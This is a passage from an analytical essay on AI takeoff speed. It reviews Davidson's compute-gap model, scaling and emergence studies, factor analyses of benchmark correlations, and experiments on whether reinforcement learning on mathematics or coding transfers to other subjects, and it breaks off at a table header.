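His own probabilities account for factors the model leaves out. He gave about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at once, which raised his probability of a very fast takeoff. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall to account for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers. In the end he gave a 20% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years, 50% that it lasts less than three and 80% that it lasts less than ten. Interpolating between these figures gives about 25% for under one year and a little over 60% for under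 five. Without discontinuities, he put about 15% on under one year and 60% on under five, so most of his probability for a takeoff of less than a year came from progress that is continuous but steep.

### Criticisms and revisions

The gap matters more than almost anything else in the model, and the evidence for it is weak. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer objected that some of this evidence measures the wrong thing. The compute needed to take a Go program from beginner to champion is a poor guide to the compute that separates the easiest paid work from the hardest. The reviewer proposed picturing a landscape in which height is how hard a task is for AI compared with people, and the gap is the difference in height between the lowest point and the highest. The comparison between brains gives only a lower limit on the gap, because it ignores the possibility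 that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. The reviewer thought Davidson should give more weight to the largest of such lower limits instead of averaging them with the other evidence.

The objection seems right, and it points to a larger gap and a slower takeoff. Davidson already conceded that brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths. His published summary uses the landscape picture but keeps the estimate of four orders of magnitude. He also took seriously that AI needed decades to cross the human range in chess and Go. One of his answers is that the range among professionals is much narrower than the range including amateurs.

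Other points in the review favour a faster takeoff. Davidson treats a better algorithm as multiplying compute by a fixed amount, but the advantage may grow with scale. In one comparison, the compute an older design needed rose as the 1.18th power of what the Transformer used. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would then make the Transformer's advantage about 150 times larger. The reviewer also wouldn't have been shocked if a new trick, like getting a model to reason in steps, had pushed AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Davidson allows for this by giving a discontinuity a small probability, but his simulation can't produce one.

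The model also has a flaw in how it fills in the levels below 20%, which its code derives from the size of the gap. If you raise the requirement for all tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leave the requirement for 20% alone, the model predicts that AI will automate its first 6% of tasks about 2.5 years earlier, although nothing has made those tasks easier. The bell curve above has the same flaw, because widening it spreads out the easy tasks as well as the hard ones.

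Some of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. He assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, but Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which is a doubling about every eight months. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, his model originally predicted AI able to do all cognitive tasks in about 2040, and newer data on compute and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. At *g* = 1, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take four years to cross even without help from AI, half as long as in his simple calculation. The group behind the updated forecast no longer uses the brain to estimate how much compute is necessary, and instead extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete.

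Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks automated, but makes each crossing point less sharp. An AI system with too little training for a task can still do it by using more computation when it runs, up to a limit. AI would therefore do many tasks with a lot of computation before it could do them with little. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and assumes a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear.

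*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on feedback than Davidson's earlier work. It includes both how research in one field helps another and how higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time. That result doesn't require most domains to reach human level together.

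### Smooth on which axis?

One objection to describing capability curves as smooth or steep is that AI ability has no natural scale like temperature's, where each extra degree is the same amount hotter. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Test scores can likewise rank models without showing how far apart their abilities are.

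Two popular graphs show the problem. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores, rises in a fairly straight line. The time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, rises exponentially. The essay argues that the two graphs show nearly the same thing, because each extra six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which is a bigger gain in minutes than all earlier progress combined, but about 1.3 doublings.

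The choice between a logarithmic and a linear axis can decide whether a jump counts as a discontinuity. Suppose a time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, and then to 64. If the trend is a doubling every year, the last model should have reached 16 hours, so it is two years ahead. If the trend is a constant gain of 4 hours a year, matching the most recent gain before the jump, the model should have reached 12 hours, so it is 13 years ahead. Davidson's threshold for a substantial discontinuity was ten years, so the model falls well short of it on the doubling trend but just clears it on the linear one.

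The small model avoids part of this difficulty because it counts tasks instead of measuring ability on a scale. Relabeling ability doesn't change the date when AI passes each task. Stretching the scale of effective compute evenly doesn't affect the result either, since *s* and *g* grow by the same factor and *s*/*g* stays the same. Tadepalli uses a similar approach. The level of technology in Tadepalli's model "has no natural units", so the conditions for an explosion depend only on ratios.

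The count still depends on which tasks are on the list and how much weight each one gets. It could climb steeply on a list of mostly programming tasks and barely rise on a list of mostly legal ones. Davidson's weights come from the 2020 economy, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Estimates of *g* also depend on which older model researchers use for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the measured gain from better algorithms varies greatly with that choice.

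## Scaling studies: do scores in different subjects rise together and smoothly?

The spreads in that model were invented, because nobody has a list of real tasks with their crossing points. Scaling studies are the closest substitute. Researchers take models trained with increasing amounts of compute, give them all the same benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed way of scoring), and plot the scores. On most benchmarks the score starts at the level of guessing, climbs, and then flattens out near the maximum. So researchers fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

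score = σ(a(x − d)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the logarithm of compute, *d* is the value of *x* at which a model gets half the marks, and *a* is how steeply the score rises with *x*. If different subjects have similar values of *d*, their scores rise together. If *a* is small, they rise gradually.

Two models trained with the same compute can still differ, because one may have more parameters and the other may have been trained on more text. Many studies account for this by first using a formula to estimate the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from the model's size and the amount of training data. They then use a fitted curve to estimate the score from the loss.

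### Finnveden's extrapolations

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Lukas Finnveden, 2020) examined whether scores in different subjects rise together and smoothly, using results OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. The benchmarks covered 11 categories, including translation, factual questions and reading comprehension. The models saw a few worked examples of each task but had no special training for it. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best score he thought possible. Where human performance had been measured, he set that best score about 5% above it.

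Most categories began to improve at similar points and improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 did about as well as expected from the smaller models' results. Finnveden found this surprising for such different tasks, but he pointed out that it is partly because researchers choose benchmarks of about the right difficulty for current models. Scores on the tests in use at any one time will therefore tend to rise together, even if the underlying skills do not.

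Arithmetic and unscrambling words didn't fit the pattern, because scores on both stayed flat at first and then rose sharply. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks are so narrow that a model that has learned the method can get nearly every question right. Tokenization may also have contributed, since one token can stand for several letters or digits, and a model has to learn which ones before it can work with them.

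The other exception was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a short description. People wrote the questions over three rounds, trying to fool a language model each time, and the benchmark's creators trained a new model on the earlier questions before each new round. Scores had barely started to rise even with the full-sized GPT-3.

Arithmetic also distorted the average. OpenAI's graph of mean performance across all benchmarks accelerated sharply at the largest model sizes, but ten of those benchmarks were arithmetic, while the typical category had four or five. When Finnveden weighted every category equally, the acceleration was much milder.

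The categories also moved together more loosely than they appear to in the graphs. In Finnveden's straight-line extrapolations, which Davidson drew on for the effective FLOP gap, the last category needed about four orders of magnitude more compute than the first to pass 90%. With S-curves, it needed about five. Both figures leave out ANLI, the worst category. If the remaining categories are treated as a random draw from the bell curve in the small model above, a range of that size suggests an *s* of about 1.5. At *g* = 1, AI would then take nearly five years to go from 20% of tasks to 99%. This is a rough estimate because scoring 90% on a benchmark is not the same as reaching human level at a job.

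Finnveden thought that near-maximum performance on these benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and that 100,000 or a million times would more likely than not be enough. He expected a model with that performance to automate many specific tasks, such as customer service, but still to be much worse than people at many important ones.

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (April 2022) checked the trend against PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's average across categories was right on trend. Its scores were also on trend for common-sense reasoning and reading, above trend for SuperGLUE (a suite of language-understanding tests), and below trend for completing passages, working out what pronouns refer to and answering factual questions. Its score on ANLI improved a lot, roughly as an S-curve would predict.

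In 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was close to the trend, though he had to use a leaked figure for its size. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, as predicted on questions about everyday events, and worse than predicted on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading that required arithmetic. Its average was again on trend.

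These predictions held up well, but the test was less strict than it looks. Finnveden noted that the newer models had better algorithms, so a model that only matched the old trend had arguably done slightly worse than expected. He also replaced the formula for his horizontal axis along the way, after DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been training models on too little data for their size.

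The benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates models on an ability scale that uses the pronoun test WinoGrande as its zero point. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 2.65. Those ratings imply WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%, so GPT-5 gains only ten points over GPT-4 on that test.

Scores on harder tests have risen too. The top tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, was among the hardest benchmarks in the same study. Later models have clearly beaten the best score from its launch.

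### Sudden gains on single tasks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were early examples. Scores stay at the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict these abilities. If that is true of many important abilities, smooth trends on existing tests provide little warning before those abilities appear.

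Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of the choice of scoring rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a score counting only exact answers can jump even while the probability the model gives each correct token rises smoothly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has to get all of them right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. The table shows seven models whose accuracy per step rises by six points at a time.

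| Accuracy per step | 62% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten steps | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 22% | 43% | 82% |

On a graph, the first row is a straight line. The second looks nearly flat for the first three models and then rises steeply. The last three improvements take success from 11% to 82%, even though the model's skill at each step has not changed suddenly.

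Both graphs are accurate, but they suit different purposes. A forecaster should look at accuracy per step, because it shows the improvement in advance. An employer who can only use finished work will care about the second row. So Schaeffer's argument is a good reply to the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but a weaker reply to the claim that they become useful quickly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress, but this seems to be mostly a question of definition.

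The same arithmetic is a reason to expect AI to reach human level at different times in different professions. A model that gets 98% of steps right completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 82% of the hundred-step tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right. So even if every profession needed the same skill, AI could reach human level much later in those with longer tasks, unless it learned to notice and correct its own mistakes.

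Some jumps may be real under any scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve only if it has enough layers (successive stages of calculation). The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer. The result does show that thresholds can exist, but the number of layers needed depends on the problem's difficulty, so a test of mixed difficulty could still show gradual progress as models got deeper. One retrieval problem is also weak evidence of how common such thresholds are in paid work.

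### Averages are easier to predict

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), David Owen tested how well benchmark scores can be extrapolated. He used scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and compared its predictions with the better models' actual scores. For models one order of magnitude of compute ahead, the predicted overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average.

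Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Predictions also required some earlier progress, because if all the models so far score close to chance, we can't tell from their scores when improvement will begin.

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors cancel out. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average is typically off by only 2. So a predictable average is not evidence that subjects rise together, because the average could be just as predictable if each task's score began rising sharply at a different time.

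A smooth average is some evidence against simultaneous jumps. Suppose AI goes from 0% to 100% on each of 100 tasks at a single level of compute. If those levels are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the average rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas if they are all the same, the average jumps all at once. The overall scores in Owen's data rose fairly smoothly, so either most tasks improved gradually or their jumps came at different times.

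Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto went beyond a single average of benchmark scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they proposed that a few components, each a weighted mixture of benchmark scores, explain much of the difference between models. Within certain model families, each tenfold increase in compute raises these components by about the same amount.

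This is roughly what Shah's premise about shared abilities would predict, whether or not one component is enough. It also fits the premise that pretraining raises those abilities together. But it doesn't support the further premise that tasks need them at close to human level, because the components come from benchmark scores, which don't measure the minimum level a job requires.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

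Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, which makes long trends hard to study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by joining 38 of them together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It uses the same S-curve as before, with a model's ability in place of the logarithm of compute:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Each model has one ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even though no single benchmark would be useful for comparing them.

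The fitting procedure isn't given dates or compute, but the abilities it estimates rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units on average, with a range from 0.28 to 0.46. At the average rate, the 1.05-unit gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute without better algorithms. But algorithms also improved. The ability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the study estimates that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, though anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is possible.

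A straight line for overall ability can hide differences between subjects. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. According to the study, this is weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The study's benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so its overall score may measure ability in those subjects better than in others.

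Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Has progress sped up?

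*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also checks whether the trend changed over time. In the best fit, the yearly gain of leading models rises from 0.35 units to 0.69 in April 2024. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the study's threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration.

The method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. But METR's data provide some independent support for an acceleration, since the doubling time of the time horizon may have fallen from about seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold speedup.

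The likely cause of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model in the dataset that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If these models caused the acceleration, much of it came from post-training rather than broader pretraining. But the fitted break comes several months before the first reasoning models, so the dates don't match perfectly.

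Even if the acceleration is real, it is a steeper trend rather than a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. At the new rate, each year brings almost two years of progress at the old rate, so getting ten years ahead of the old trend would take more than ten years. The abruptness claim depends mainly on whether the rate keeps increasing.

### Scores without a human scale

Few of these studies report where human performance lies on the curve, which we need to know to judge whether AI reaches human level in many domains at once. Owen's study is a partial exception. It put human level on BIG-Bench at 80% and predicted that models would pass this at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. But this prediction is for the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't show whether AI passes people on most of the tasks at about that point or on some of them far earlier than others.

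Even if models' scores in two subjects follow the same curve, they can reach human level at very different amounts of compute. For example, a law test and a chemistry test might both have WinoGrande's slope, with every model scoring the same on both, while human lawyers score 50% on theirs and human chemists score 95%. Going from 50% to 95% takes 2.9 units of ability, which at 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute is more than seven orders of magnitude. If both tests were three times as steep, the gap would still be about two and a half orders of magnitude.

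Separate scores for each subject don't solve this. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but it scales them all to match the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as you would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. The scores compare models with each other, so if every model were far better than people at mathematics and far worse at software, a typical model could still have the same score in both.

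The lack of a human scale also makes forecasts of effective compute hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after an AI company fully automates its research. If the straight line in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* continued that far, this would be a little over twice the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That paper raises the question of which tasks a model two such steps ahead could do, but its ability scale can't be used to answer it.

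## Correlation studies: is there one general ability?

Shah's argument starts from the premise that most cognitive tasks draw on a few shared abilities. If so, a model that beats other models at law should usually beat them at chemistry and programming too. Researchers can check this from benchmark scores alone, using methods psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

These studies measure correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the difference between people's scores across many tests.

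### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Here are invented results for five models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Law | Chemistry | Programming | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 33.3 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50.0 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 70 | 66.7 |
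| E | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 |

If you had to guess all 15 scores knowing only the average for each benchmark, you would guess 70 for every model in law, 40 in chemistry and 50 in programming. The squared errors of these guesses add up to 3,000.

If you also know each model's average, you can adjust your guesses. Model B averages 6.7 points below the overall average of 53.3, so you lower its three guesses by 6.7 points, to 63.3, 33.3 and 43.3. Doing this for every model cuts the total squared error to 267. Using one number per model has removed 91% of the error, which is what it means for a component to explain 91% of the variance.

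The analysis finds the weights that remove the most error. In this table the best weights are nearly equal, so a plain average does almost as well. Each further component then removes as much of the remaining error as possible.

The percentage depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. With four benchmarks, it explains 25% even if they are uncorrelated, and 92.5% if every correlation is 0.9. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the part of each score that no other benchmark shares, so its percentages are not directly comparable with these.

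### How strong is the common factor?

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

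The comparison with people somewhat overstates how strongly the models' abilities are correlated. Many of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only how much the models have learned.

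Tests of the same subject also weren't always more strongly correlated than tests of different subjects. Law and ethics correlated with health at 0.98, while the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If each subject mostly required its own abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

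Other collections of models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a leaderboard from July 2026 on which 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores for all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance.

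Zhu's result is especially useful because four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, whereas most earlier studies relied on exam questions. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu also tried to predict each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The difference is small, and the plain average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

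Some studies find more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues aimed to keep enough to explain 85% of the variance, which can require several small factors even if one is much larger than the rest. Zhu kept only factors larger than random data would produce, which left one. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

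### General capability and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks created since 2023. The first principal component explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

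Burnham describes two worlds that would produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

A subject that nobody works on should still improve with the others in the deep world, but fall behind in the contingent one. In the contingent world, domains would reach human level together only if developers happened to spend enough on all of them at the right times. That world resembles Reed's view that AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise.

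Burnham treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, though he notes that this training might also carry over well to other tasks. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so correlations can't show which one we are in. Training a model on one subject and testing it on others would be more informative.

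### Other reasons for scores to correlate

Scores can correlate because later models are better at everything. Suppose four models released in one year have law and chemistry scores of 40 and 40, 40 and 50, 50 and 40, and 50 and 50. A model's law score doesn't help predict its chemistry score, so the correlation is zero. The next year, four new models repeat the pattern with every score 20 points higher, and the correlation is again zero. But across all eight models, the correlation is 0.8, and the first component explains 90% of the variance.

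The scores for METR's time horizon are an example of this. Epoch AI notes that they cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

One remedy is to subtract the trend over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first component explained 90% of the variance before the adjustment and 77% after. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no drop. So release dates probably inflate the common factor, but they don't fully account for it.

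Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. A standard factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, which Kearns considers mostly a stand-in for size. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

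Kearns's preferred analysis replaces the dominant factor with three main abilities that start to rise at different model sizes. Simple counting and parsing come first, then logical deduction and recognising sarcasm, and finally keeping track of objects through many steps. But he got almost the same three abilities from an analysis that left out model size and only rescaled the scores to fit an S-curve, so the rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor. If so, the three abilities are weaker evidence for staggered progress than they appear, and it is harder to dismiss the dominant factor as a stand-in for size.

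Model size and release date are confounds if the question is whether a single ability underlies all the scores. But the simultaneity claim is about what happens as effective compute grows, and larger and later models usually have more of it. If these models are better at nearly everything, that is roughly what the premise about pretraining predicts.

Overlapping training data could also produce a common factor without a shared ability, because a company that collects twice as much good text will usually get more court judgments and more chemistry papers.

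Developers also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, and a company with a large budget can do this for all of them. That would raise the correlations between scores, but uneven preparation can lower them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model the same kind of preparation before testing. The models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much more closely. Some of the apparent differences in ability had come from how familiar each model was with the style of test.

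Saturated benchmarks weaken correlations too. If every new model scores between 96% and 98% on a test, the remaining differences may come mostly from luck and faulty questions, so they will hardly correlate with scores on other tests. The models might still differ greatly on harder questions in the same subject.

### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that it has. He divided models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

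| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

On his account, the common factor was strongest when every company was training larger models in much the same way. It weakened as companies began to specialise and reasoning models arrived, because these models did especially well on difficult mathematics and science.

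That is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce, and with seven models the first component reached 64% in one trial out of twenty. With four, this would happen more often. So the last figure can't establish that the common factor weakened, or even that there still was one.

Krakauer puts more weight on the drop between the two middle periods, from 92% to 77% if GPQA Diamond is included. He says models released within six months of each other share almost no trend over time, so the drop must reflect real differences between them. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and models improved a lot during it, so some of the drop may come from comparing a wide range of models with a narrower one. Scores on the older benchmarks were also getting close to the maximum.

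He also reports that once the first component is removed, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. But removing that component produces negative correlations by itself, because a model that is above its own average in some subjects has to be below it in others. With five equally correlated benchmarks, every remaining correlation would be −0.25 even if there were no trade-off.

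### Correlation and crossing points

Even a perfect general factor would not show that AI reaches human level in many domains at once. In the table of five invented models, the first component would still explain 91% of the variance if every chemistry score were 30 points higher. This is because the calculation uses only how far each model is from the average on each benchmark, and does not use human scores.

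Suppose the best model scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a law test in five successive years, and 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 on a chemistry test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, and one component explains all the variance. If lawyers score 60 on the law test and chemists score 80 on the chemistry test, AI reaches human level in law in year 2 and, at the same rate of progress, in chemistry in year 11. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, reaching human level in chemistry takes a billion times as much effective compute as in law.

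Models can also reach human level in several subjects at once even if scores in those subjects don't correlate among models of the same age. In the example with four models a year, suppose the human score is 55 in both law and chemistry. No model reaches 55 in either subject in the first year, and every model passes it in both the next year, although the correlation between the two subjects is zero within each year.

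Scores on different benchmarks can rise at different rates even when they share a common factor. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, yet all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component. The best models passed 90% on different benchmarks at different times.

Language models can have "jagged", meaning very uneven, abilities and still fit a single general factor. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by how much they demand of 18 predefined abilities, thinks it is inconsistent to call models jagged and also say they have only one to three underlying abilities. But a general factor describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness usually describes how they differ from people. For example, every model could be much better at exams than at planning a month of work, with better models still being better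 at both.

The team's other objection is more serious for forecasting. Factor analysis detects an ability only if models differ in it, so it will miss anything that nearly all of them have or nearly all of them lack. For example, if no current model has a memory that lasts for weeks, such memory won't appear as a factor, however many jobs depend on it.

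## Training experiments: do gains in one subject carry over to others?

We can test which of Burnham's two worlds we are in by training a model on mathematics alone and seeing whether it also gets better at law and medicine.

Whether gains carry over matters more than it did a few years ago, because since late 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Pretraining covers many subjects at once, but developers have to choose which subjects these tasks come from. If the gains stay within those subjects, AI could become far better at mathematics and programming than at other work.

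### How training on checkable tasks works

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a run of this kind. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks built by experts. Each round had three steps:

1. The model receives 16 tasks, such as a request to add a feature to an existing program. It tries each one eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random.
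2. When an attempt ends, a computer runs tests that the model has not seen. The reward is the share of requirements met, so meeting 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. If a change to existing software breaks something that used to work, the reward is zero.
3. An algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same task. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

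Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 5% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. So the method works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, and it depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

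In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the solution itself. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of a good solution written by a person or a stronger model.

The check is easiest to build for mathematics and programming. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built checks for six subjects. For mathematics and logic puzzles, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For programming, it runs the code. Science answers can be worded in many ways, so a small language model judges whether they match the known answer. None of these checks would work for a closing speech to a jury, because it has no known right answer and no test to run.

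### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. On a mathematics competition, the score rose from 13% to 56% with reinforcement learning and to 52% with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning copy also improved at programming and following instructions, but the supervised copy got worse at both, falling from 30% to 22% on programming and from 69% to 42% on following instructions.

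*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same collection of problems and added Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after reinforcement learning on mathematics only.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
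|---|---|---|---|
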